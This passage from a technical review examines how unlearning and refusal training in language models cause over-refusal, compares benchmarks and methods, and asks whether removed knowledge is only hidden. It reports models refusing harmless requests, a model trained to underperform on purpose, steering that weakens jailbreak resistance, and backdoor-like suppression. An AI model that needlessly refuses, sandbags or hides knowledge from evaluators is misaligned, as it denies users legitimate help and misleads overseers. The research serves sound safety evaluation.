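where v is a direction of length 1 and c sets the strength of the push. To find v, a probe learned to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. A second version used a random direction, and both versions trained the model to keep its activations on encyclopedia text unchanged.

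The refusal score in the table is the percentage of answers to harmless instructions that contain a stock refusal phrase.

| Model and direction | Refusal score | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 8.6 | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, random | 9.6 | 54.9% | 26.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, refusal | 37.5 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 3.8 | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 4.8 | 62.7% | 34.0% |
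| Llama-3-8B, refusal | 100.0 | 62.5% | 31.8% |

The random direction reduced dangerous knowledge about as well as the refusal direction and hardly affected refusals, so the over-refusal came from the choice of direction rather than from unlearning itself. After being steered toward refusal, Llama refused every harmless instruction, but its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. A developer who relied on MMLU would not have noticed that the assistant was unusable.

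The retained text probably contributed to the over-refusal, because it included no instructions and so gave the model no examples of requests it should still answer. Circuit breakers, which push activations away from harmful text without aiming at refusal, caused much smaller increases in refusals of ordinary requests.

### Tests of harmless requests

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues used to test Llama, has 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in games or sports, definitions, historical events and nonsensical claims of discrimination. Another 200 questions are harmful versions of these with as few words changed as possible, so a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything.

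The questions are short, in English and unrelated to any earlier conversation. Some are unlikely to come up in practice, such as why white grapes should not have children. Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing the test reveals a weakness, passing it doesn't prove that a model handles harmless requests well in general. Small changes are also hard to detect with only 250 questions. If a model refuses 5% of them, the standard error is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 250), or 1.4 percentage points, so a rise of two points could easily be chance.

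OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 machine-written requests that resemble harmful ones. According to *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), it also has a harder subset and a set of toxic requests for comparison. The same calculation gives a sampling error below 0.1 points for the full set. Even a large test can miss refusals near the unlearned subject if few of its questions concern that subject.

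*Unlearning That Lasts* tests whether JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions in the forget set, also causes refusals on related questions. After forgetting facts about five historical events, a Llama model with 3 billion weights answered 400 questions about related subjects, each in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% resembled refusals and 0.8% were broken repetitions of refusal words, for a total of 4.2%. The rate was 0.5% on space missions but 9.0% on subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

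Refusals also depended on how a question was worded. About 12% of the questions drew a refusal in at least one of their ten wordings, so asking each question only once would have missed many of them. Refusal rates may be higher on new questions, because these 400 came from the retain set used in training.

### ConceptGuard's matched pairs

XSTest mostly compares requests with similar wording, while ConceptGuard compares harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script to steal personal data, and the harmless one is for advice on protecting it. Kale and Harris collected 2,583 such pairs on 68 subjects, including cybersecurity, disinformation and chemical synthesis. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote the harmless questions and answers.

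The researchers first trained models to give both the harmful and the harmless answers, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful ones. One of these, UNDIAL, trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. Another language model rated the harmfulness of answers to the harmful requests and the helpfulness of answers to the harmless ones, both from 0 to 1. Separation is the helpfulness rating minus the harmfulness rating.

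| Version | Harm, Qwen-2.5-3B | Help | Separation | Harm, Llama-3.1-8B | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
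| Then UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the useful ones, even though training included the harmless half. SimNPO and RMU kept more of the useful answers but also more of the harmful ones. On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, separation rose to 0.53 for RMU and 0.41 for SimNPO.

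The last two rows give the clearest evidence on refusal training. Adding refusals to the harmless examples did not reduce harm, but it lowered helpfulness by about 0.2 in both models. The training data paired each harmful request with a harmless one, but this balance alone did not prevent the drop in helpfulness. The comparison covers only direct requests, so the refusals might still have helped against jailbreaks.

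The helpfulness scores are not compliance rates. The original Llama scored only 0.26, but it is unlikely to have refused three-quarters of questions on subjects such as protecting personal data. Ronchetti's four models originally answered nearly all the harmless requests. Kale and Harris wrote their test questions from the training answers and did not tune each method separately, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

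Results for individual subjects also varied by model. Questions about automation were among the three best-separated subjects for three of the four methods on Qwen, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will handle a subject well just because another model did.

Many of ConceptGuard's harmless questions ask about defence or education, which may make them easier to recognise as harmless than borderline requests. For example, a security tester's request to break into a system with the owner's permission looks more like theft than a question about protecting data does. A model could therefore get a good separation score on ConceptGuard and still over-refuse harder requests.

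### Telling refusals from other bad answers

The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Another way is to have a language model classify each answer. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with labels from human readers. The table combines full and partial refusals.

| Model | Harmless: human | Phrases | GPT-4 | Harmful: human | Phrases | GPT-4 |
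|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral, no prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Mistral, safety prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

Both automatic methods ranked the models in the same order as the human readers did on harmless questions, but the rates they produced could be far off. By either method, Mistral with a safety prompt appeared to answer about a third of the harmful questions, when it had at least partly refused almost all of them. Phrase matching also counted a sympathetic answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". GPT-4 missed most partial refusals and refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful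 answers.

Newer model judges may do better. Maskey and colleagues used a judge with three categories: direct answer, direct refusal, and indirect refusal, which offers something else without answering the question. A second judge did not classify every response, but the two agreed on 95.2% of those it did. A manual check of a sample also supported the labels, which matters because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Kale and Harris, however, had to rewrite their judge's instructions to raise its agreement with human readers from 0.44 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

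Evaluating unlearned models requires at least two more categories. An answer may be broken, like JensUn's repeated refusal words, or it may avoid the question without any sign of refusal, like the vague answer about potassium nitrate. A judge can catch these failures more easily if it is given the original model's answer alongside the new one. The rate of each kind of failure is worth reporting separately, because a user can recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but might rely on a fluent but wrong answer.

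### The separation score

Ronchetti's separation score uses compliance rates instead of ratings. Qwen3.5-4B originally answered all of the harmless requests and 22.5% of the harmful ones, so its score was 1 − 0.225 = 0.775. The score rose to 0.961 after unlearning. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0.

Different failures can produce the same score. A model that answers 80% of harmless requests and 2.5% of harmful ones also scores 0.775, but its users would have a very different experience from those of the original Qwen. Developers should therefore report both compliance rates with the score.

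### Base rates

The separation score gives harmless and harmful requests equal weight, but real users mostly send harmless ones. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and that unlearning raises over-refusal by two percentage points while cutting harmful compliance from 20% to 4%. The separation score rises by 0.14, which looks like a clear improvement. The numbers of answers give a different impression:

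good answers lost = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

harmful answers prevented = 100 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 16

The model loses about 12 good answers for each harmful answer it prevents. This ratio depends heavily on the share of harmful requests.

| Harmful share of requests | Good answers lost | Harmful answers prevented | Good answers lost per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 1.6 | 125 |
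| 1% | 198 | 16 | 12 |
| 10% | 180 | 160 | 1.1 |

The over-refusal rate in this calculation has to be measured on ordinary requests. XSTest consists entirely of questions that sound dangerous, so its rate would greatly exaggerate the loss for most services. If such questions made up 5% of harmless requests, and the model began refusing an additional 40% of them but no more of the others, its refusal rate across all harmless requests would rise by two percentage points.

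These counts aren't enough to decide whether the trade is worthwhile, because the answers differ in value. Refusing to explain how to kill a Python process wastes a minute of a programmer's time, while refusing to explain the symptoms of an overdose could lead to a death. A harmful answer might repeat what anyone can find in a library, or it might supply the one step an attacker was missing. At a harmful share of 1%, the change is worthwhile only if preventing an average harmful answer is worth more than about 12 average good answers. This could be the case for instructions for a weapon, but not for rude jokes.

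People can also try again after a refusal. A user with a harmless question can often rephrase it, so 198 overstates the loss. If an attacker's attempts succeeded independently, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 89% of the time at a compliance rate of 20%, and 34% of the time at 4%. Röttger and colleagues add that some needless refusals may be worth accepting because they close off a route for attackers. For example, a model that refuses to plan a massacre for a television script fails a few writers, but it also stops people from getting the same plan by claiming to write fiction.

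## Reducing over-refusal without restoring the harmful behaviour

Removing an adapter ends the over-refusal it caused but also brings back the harmful behaviour. Developers can instead change fewer weights, weaken the update, train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, use a different optimiser or write better replacement answers. However, changes that reduce needless refusals often reduce appropriate ones too.

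### Editing only the weights tied to refusal

C-ΔΘ restricts the update to a *circuit*, a small set of components with a large effect on whether the model refuses one category of request. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested it on five categories (crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content) and six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights, or 30 settings in total.

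To find the circuit, they run the model twice on the same harmful request, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a helpful answer. They then estimate how much the model's next-token prediction in the refusal run would change if a single output channel of a feed-forward block took its activation from the other run. The 15–20% of channels with the largest effects form the circuit, which contains less than 5% of the model's weights.

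They next train two copies of the model on the harmful requests, changing only the weights in the circuit. One copy, with weights θ⁺, learns to begin with a refusal, and the other, with weights θ⁻, learns to begin by agreeing. The edited model is

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model and α sets the strength of the edit. The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned, such as giving a short stock phrase, and leave the difference between refusing and agreeing.

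For comparison, Kasliwal and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on about 700 harmful requests per category, all paired with refusals. Across the 30 settings, these adapters refused 93–100% of harmful requests but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. The original models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless requests. The adapters' lowest rate of refusing harmless requests, 18.6%, was for hate speech in Gemma-3-4B, where C-ΔΘ refused only 1.2% of harmless requests and still refused 91.0% of harmful ones.

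The table shows all five categories for that model. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused. The contrastive adapter uses the same subtraction as C-ΔΘ, but it has LoRA matrices in every linear layer and does not use a circuit.

| Category | Original model | Refusal-only adapter | Contrastive adapter, strength 1 | Contrastive adapter, strength 1.5 | C-ΔΘ |
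|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8%, 0.4% | 99.8%, 57.0% | 83.6%, 2.2% | 96.0%, 7.8% | 90.8%, 2.8% |
| Hate speech | 64.6%, 0.4% | 99.6%, 18.6% | 86.4%, 1.0% | 92.4%, 1.4% | 91.0%, 1.2% |
| Health advice | 4.6%, 0.4% | 99.4%, 83.4% | 47.2%, 4.2% | 89.0%, 40.2% | 52.2%, 9.6% |
| Legal opinions | 1.0%, 0.4% | 99.2%, 90.8% | 23.8%, 3.2% | 81.8%, 34.4% | 36.8%, 11.2% |
| Sexual content | 8.0%, 0.4% | 99.6%, 68.6% | 83.0%, 3.6% | 99.0%, 32.2% | 74.2%, 3.2% |

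On hate speech, the contrastive adapter at strength 1.5 almost matched C-ΔΘ. On sexual content, at strength 1, it refused nine percentage points more of the harmful requests than C-ΔΘ did, with nearly the same over-refusal. In this model, most of the improvement over the refusal-only adapter seems to come from the subtraction and a well-chosen strength, and little from the circuit.

Kasliwal and colleagues also ran the refusal-only adapter at full strength, although they tuned the strength of the other methods. They reasoned that this adapter has no strength to adjust, but a developer can scale down any LoRA update. A weaker version would probably have refused fewer requests of both kinds, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show the best result that refusal-only training can achieve.

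Results on Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence that using a circuit helps. An adapter limited to the feed-forward output matrices, but without a circuit, refused 86.0% of crime requests and 15.4% of harmless ones, while C-ΔΘ refused 83.6% of crime requests and 2.6% of harmless ones. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the lowest-scoring components instead of the highest-scoring ones, refusals of harmful requests fell by about 20 points on average. But even in this model, the circuit did not always help. For sexual content, C-ΔΘ refused 7.2% of harmless requests and the adapter without a circuit refused 3.8%, though they refused harmful requests at almost the same rate.

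Across all 30 settings, with one run each, C-ΔΘ refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful requests and between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless ones. The harmless requests were general instructions rather than look-alikes of the harmful ones, so over-refusal on look-alikes is probably higher. Some of the requests counted as harmful are mild. One health example asks for "three words on feeling unwell today", which many developers would want their model to answer.

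The edits also affect categories they weren't meant to change. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 90% of the health requests in a separate benchmark, up from 50%, though there were only ten such requests. The circuits for different categories overlap heavily. On average, two circuits shared 57% of their combined components, compared with about 11% for two random sets of the same size. A developer who wants a model to refuse help with crime but answer medical questions therefore can't rely on the circuit to separate the two.

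Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, stayed within 1.5 points of the original for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. However, Llama's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content.

### Turning the update down

The easiest way to correct over-refusal is to reduce the existing adapter's strength, which requires no new training. The contrastive adapter for health advice in Gemma-3-4B shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

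| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 89.2% |

Lowering the setting from 2 to 1.5 cuts needless refusals by 49 percentage points and wanted ones by 10. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 cuts needless refusals by another 36 points, but wanted ones by another 42. The best setting may lie between 1 and 1.5, but Kasliwal and colleagues didn't test any values there.

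Reduced strength may also explain a drop in over-refusal that the paper credits to merging. Over-refusal was about 6% with either of Gemma's edits for health advice and sexual content alone, and 1.6% with the two merged. The merging procedure averages the edits where both change a component and halves the change where only one does, so the merged model contains each edit at half strength. Wanted refusals also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6% for health advice and from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content. Comparing the merged model with each edit alone at half strength would show whether merging helped.

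### Training on both sides of the boundary

C-ΔΘ's two training runs contain no harmless requests, so only the circuit, the subtraction and the choice of strength protect against over-refusal. Null-space projection protects activations typical of harmless requests but doesn't train the model to answer them. RULE (reinforcement unlearning) does, by rewarding the model for refusing questions in the forget set and for answering closely related ones.

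*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse questions about particular real people, such as Stephen King. For the boundary set, another model rewrote each question to ask about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling, while keeping its form.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to refuse from written examples about the person. It then produces several answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. With a bracket worth 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the reward is

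r = ½[refuses] + ½[names the person] for a forget question, and

r = ½[does not refuse] + ½[resembles the reference answer] for a boundary question.

In one version, called GRPO, the size of the update depends on how an answer compares with the others to the same question. Suppose the model gives four answers to a question about Rowling: a needless refusal, an answer unlike the reference and two that resemble it. Their rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Training therefore discourages the refusal most strongly, whereas refusal-only training does not directly discourage it.

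This calculation also shows why the first stage matters. If the model never refuses a question about King, its answers may all earn the same reward, and reinforcement learning then has no differences in reward to train on.

The table shows what each part contributes. The first two scores measure how closely answers match the correct ones, so the score for the person should fall and the score for related subjects should stay high. Naturalness combines a language model's ratings of how readable, helpful and truthful the answers to questions about the person are.

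| Version | Questions about the person | Questions about related subjects | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Written refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| Rewards only | 71.4 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| Both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| Both stages, boundary set replaced | 19.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions about unrelated people from the rest of the benchmark. The score on related subjects fell from 73.7 to 23.6, which is strong evidence that the harmless examples need to resemble the forget set closely. They call this failure universal refusal, but some of the model's answers were probably broken, because a model that refused everything in fluent English should have scored higher than 25.4 for naturalness.

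Boundary training didn't undo the damage from the first stage, however. The written refusals had already lowered the score on related subjects from 87.6 to 77.4, and the second stage lowered it a little further, to 73.7. Its main benefit was much more thorough forgetting. NPO with a penalty for diverging from the original model kept the score on related subjects slightly higher, at 77.6, but its score for the person fell only to 45.4.

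Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that RULE generalises better than refusal training alone. They compare upper limits on the two methods' errors, assuming that refusal training could refuse every harmless question because it uses no harmless examples. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so the experiments are better evidence.

These experiments concern knowledge of named people, and Zhang and colleagues trained all the model's weights rather than an adapter. The second stage took about half an hour per person on four graphics cards. The boundary is harder to learn for harmful requests, because the two requests in a pair may share a subject and differ only in what the user wants. The matched political requests that López-Ávila and colleagues wrote would suit this kind of reward, but RULE has no results on such pairs.

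A developer who tried it would also need a better way to detect refusals. RULE searches for set phrases, including "should" or "must" followed by words such as "check" or "verify". Zhang and colleagues report that this search agreed with human labels in over 95% of the cases they sampled. But harmless safety advice often contains such phrases. If an answer told someone they "should check" a smoke alarm, RULE would count it as a refusal and halve its reward.

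*X-Boundary* applies the idea of a boundary set to activations instead of answers. It trains the model to separate the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless borderline requests. This addresses a weakness of circuit breakers, whose retain set may contain few harmless requests close to the harmful ones. If the two groups of activations are far apart, a change aimed at the harmful group is less likely to affect the harmless one.

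### Changing the optimiser

Forgetting and retaining can interfere with each other even when the training data covers both. The Adam optimiser bases each step on a running average of recent gradients. If training alternates between the forget set and the retain set, a step meant to protect harmless answers partly follows gradients from earlier steps on the forget set.

DualOptim avoids this by keeping a separate average for each goal. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, found that this helped language models only slightly, since the two gradients don't always conflict and separate averages can't share what they have in common. Their new version keeps a shared average B and two corrections, Δ_f for forgetting and Δ_r for retaining. Leaving out an adjustment for the first few steps, the updates are

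B ← βB + (1 − β)g

Δ_f ← βΔ_f + (1 − β)(g_f − B)

where g is the current gradient from either set, g_f is the gradient from the forget set and β is a constant such as 0.9. The rule for Δ_r is the same with the retain gradient. A forgetting step then follows B + Δ_f, and a retaining step follows B + Δ_r.

Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1 for forgetting and −1 for retaining. The shared average settles near zero and the corrections near 1 and −1, so each step follows its own goal. If both gradients are always 1, the shared average settles at 1 and the corrections shrink to zero.

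Zhong and colleagues tested the method on safety training using Bianchi and colleagues' design, which mixes 20,000 ordinary instructions with 2,000 safety examples. They started from a Llama-3-8B model trained to follow instructions. The safety column gives the average share of safe answers on four sets of harmful requests, and general ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Training | Safe answers | General ability | Over-refusal on XSTest |
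|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.4% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Both goals in every step | 96.5% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Alternating steps, one average | 97.9% | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| DualOptim | 97.6% | 31.6% | 30.27% |
| DualOptim, 8-bit averages | 97.2% | 31.7% | 28.27% |
| DualOptim+ | 97.4% | 32.8% | 28.13% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that DualOptim+ effectively reduces exaggerated safety, but the table gives little support for this. The gap between 30.27% and 28.13% is about five of XSTest's 250 questions. With so few questions, a single rate near 28% has a sampling error of almost three percentage points. They averaged over three runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Ordinary training with both goals in every step did as well as DualOptim+, and so did its predecessor when it stored its averages with fewer bits.

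All the trained models refused more than a quarter of the harmless questions, while the starting model refused only one. A better optimiser can balance the existing examples but can't add missing ones, such as harmless requests that sound dangerous.

DualOptim+ may still help preserve other abilities, since its average on the general benchmarks was about a point higher than that of the alternatives. It needs three times as much memory as Adam for the optimiser's averages. For an adapter with 70 million weights, it stores 420 million numbers instead of 140 million, which is still small compared with a frozen model of 7 billion weights. Zhong and colleagues report that their results on TOFU's invented authors held up when they used LoRA.

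### Offering something better than a refusal

No remedy will prevent every needless refusal, so the content of the refusal also matters. ALTSTEER replaces the flat refusal with a constructive alternative. For example, a model asked to write a fake bank email could decline and offer to explain how to recognise one. This offer would be of little use to a scammer, but it might give a worried customer whose question the model had misread most of what they needed.

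Such answers can make over-refusal look lower than it is, because they leave the user's original question unanswered. A developer could count them as indirect refusals, as Maskey and colleagues did, and also rate how useful the alternative was to a person with a harmless purpose.

The choice of rating matters too. In RULE's experiments, helpfulness on questions about the forgotten person rose from 34.8 after refusal training to 71.9 after reinforcement learning. But under the rating instructions, a refusal that named Stephen King scored 5 out of 5 and a plain "I don't know" scored 1. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for naming him, so it had been trained on much of what the test measured. One of its replies, that it was "not familiar with" King, also received full marks for truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish that the model had lost this knowledge, so the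 reply may have been false.

The most useful alternative depends on the request. A person with symptoms of an overdose needs an emergency number and immediate instructions, while a programmer whose question about killing a process sounds violent needs only the original answer. Writing varied alternatives takes more work than using one stock refusal, and someone has to check that none of the alternatives contains part of the harmful answer.

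### Corrections that weaken other refusals

A developer can also reduce over-refusal by steering the model's activations away from refusal while it answers. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* found that this kind of steering preserved refusals of ordinary harmful requests but made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The steered models would therefore have passed a test with only direct requests, even though they had become less safe.

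One possible explanation uses the refusal margin from Sweeney's experiments, which is positive when the model prefers to refuse. The margins below are invented, and the steering lowers each by 2.

| Request | Margin before | Margin after | Preferred response after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 1 | −1 | Answers |
| Harmful, asked directly | 8 | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Answers |

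With steering, the model answers the harmless request and still refuses the direct harmful one. However, it also answers the jailbreak, because that request began with the same small margin as the harmless one. To avoid this, the correction would have to distinguish the two requests instead of shifting both by the same amount. The problem was more severe when Maskey and colleagues removed Llama's refusal direction, since the model then answered even many direct harmful requests.

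A developer might instead treat the needless refusals as behaviour to unlearn, and train the model to stop refusing in the affected subject. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* found that doing this for cybersecurity also weakened refusals in other subjects. The overlapping circuits that Kasliwal and colleagues found may explain why. If the same components help the model refuse requests about crime, health and hate speech, a change made for one subject will easily affect the others. But their experiments strengthened refusals and used different models, so they don't test this explanation directly.

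A correction for over-refusal therefore needs its own forget set, containing only refusals of requests confirmed to be harmless, each paired with the answer the model should give. It also needs a retain set of refusals the model should keep, drawn from several subjects. After training, the developer should repeat the original safety tests, including jailbreaks. If harmful compliance has risen in any subject, the developer should not keep the change just because the average over-refusal rate fell.

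## Checking whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden

A model can pass every safety test its developer runs and still retain the knowledge its developer tried to remove. When the WMDP test appeared in March 2024, TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* quoted Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which helped create the test. He thought a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe, but later studies give reason to doubt this.

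The claim that a model has unlearned a behaviour can mean any of three things. *Initial suppression* means that the model no longer shows the behaviour when asked for it directly. *Durable suppression* means that the behaviour also stays away under varied questioning and after further training. *Removal* means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge behind the behaviour, so the model would have to relearn it from scratch. How much a developer has to show depends mainly on what outsiders can do to the model.

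| Model and purpose | What outsiders control | What the developer needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant that should stop being rude | Their own messages | Initial suppression in ordinary conversations |
| Hosted assistant that should not explain how to make weapons | Their own messages, including jailbreaks | Durable suppression under varied questioning and after the developer's own updates |
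| Hosted model that customers can fine-tune | Their messages and some of the training | Durable suppression under both |
| Downloadable weights that hold dangerous knowledge | Everything | Removal |
| Any model that has to forget a person's records | Varies | Removal |

Removal has no clear meaning for a tendency such as rudeness, so durable suppression is the most that a developer would want there.

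### Asking in other ways

The easiest check beyond asking direct questions is to reword them, but studies disagree about how much this reveals. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models made many errors on the questions used in training and far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), however, scores on forgotten facts changed by at most 3.7 percentage points between the original questions and unseen rewordings, and the rewordings rarely recovered forgotten facts. The variety of the training questions might explain part of the disagreement, since NPO removed far more of the Challenger facts when Peleg and colleagues used a more varied dataset.

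A model can also pass a test of forgetting in one language and fail it in another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned, in English, facts about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. It met the benchmark's standard for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in Devanagari script. Unlearning in Hindi carried over even less reliably to the other languages.

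A harder test can reveal less of what a model still knows. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* also asked questions in one language and made the model reply in another. The average overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.066 to 0.024 in one setting and from 0.042 to 0.020 in the other. The overlap fell because replying in a second language was more difficult, which hid some of what the model knew, and not because the model had forgotten more.

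Forgotten information can also return in a different format. *TULIP* (2026) reports that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO sometimes changed only the form of an answer and kept the correct fact. One would expect this, because these losses can leave paraphrases of the correct answer likely.

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) reached a similar conclusion. In a controlled study, standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that they had not. In such studies, the highest recovery rate over many prompts is a poor guide to what a typical prompt would recover, and a prompt that contains hints might produce the right answer even from a model that never learned the information. Giving the same prompts to such a model would separate recovery from guessing.

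### Knowledge that the test score misses

Looking inside a model can reveal knowledge that its answers do not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside public models that other developers had trained to unlearn dangerous computer security knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

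Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes 23 models whose accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 security questions had dropped toward the level of guessing while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model could, for example, give the letters A to D nearly equal probabilities and so score about 25%, yet give the text of the right answer ten times the probability of any other answer.

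The figure of 14 depends on a cut-off at half of the questions. A model that ranked the correct answer first on 49% of them would not count, even though guessing would give about 25%, so the other nine models may also have kept much of the knowledge. But a model can sometimes pick the most plausible of four answers about a subject without having been trained on it. Infobae points out that the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia adds that the results concern particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

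Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which the models lost their accuracy. The first involves neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires:

h′ = h + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here h is the activation before the block, aᵢ is how strongly neuron i fires on the current text, and vᵢ is its vector. In the models with the best test results, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on security text than they had before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. If a neuron used to add a vector of length 0.1, firing 50 times more strongly would raise that length to 5, which could outweigh everything the other neurons add. This noise disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place.

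Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger changes how a model behaves. Here the trigger is the text's subject. In some models, a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 accounted for at least part of the lost accuracy, while neurons chosen at random accounted for almost none. An earlier post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), explained RMU in much the same way, as flooding the model's activations with "junk" whenever the text is hazardous. Without the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge.

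The second mechanism appeared in models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR. These models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it in the layers near the output. Late suppression is consistent with the training losses, which penalise only output probabilities, so a change in those layers is enough to satisfy them. The damage also spreads to text on other subjects.

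An adapter could easily remove a behaviour or only hide it. It adds an adjustment to the output of frozen weights, and the facts in those weights survive unless the adjustment happens to cancel them. Ronchetti's unlearned Qwen model refused far more harmful requests but lost almost no multiple-choice accuracy, so it had evidently kept most of its knowledge.

### Evidence that some knowledge does go

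Another test of models' internal states gives a more favourable result for two of the same methods. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal state to estimate whether the model recognises the right answer, even when its output does not reveal this. For comparison, the table gives the scores on items the models do not know.

| Model | Recognition score | Score on unknown items |
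|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform on purpose | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained with circuit breakers | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before RMU | 0.85 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on biology, before unlearning | 0.85 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B on biology, after RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on biology, after NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Circuit breakers evidently hid the answers but left the knowledge readable. RMU and NPO, by contrast, lowered the scores almost to those for unknown items, which the paper describes as erasure. The scores fell less in Zephyr-7B, from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and to 0.51 with NPO.

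A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. If RMU fills the activations with noise, the noise could spoil the measurement just as it spoils the model's answers. The 2024 post on RMU supports this, because much of the knowledge came back once the noise was gone. Unlearning computer security alone also reduced the scores for biology (from 0.91 to 0.68) and chemistry (from 0.76 to 0.51), so the low scores may partly reflect general damage. The conflict with Shone and Dunlap over NPO is harder to explain, but both findings could be right, because the models differed and the Qwen result concerns biology.

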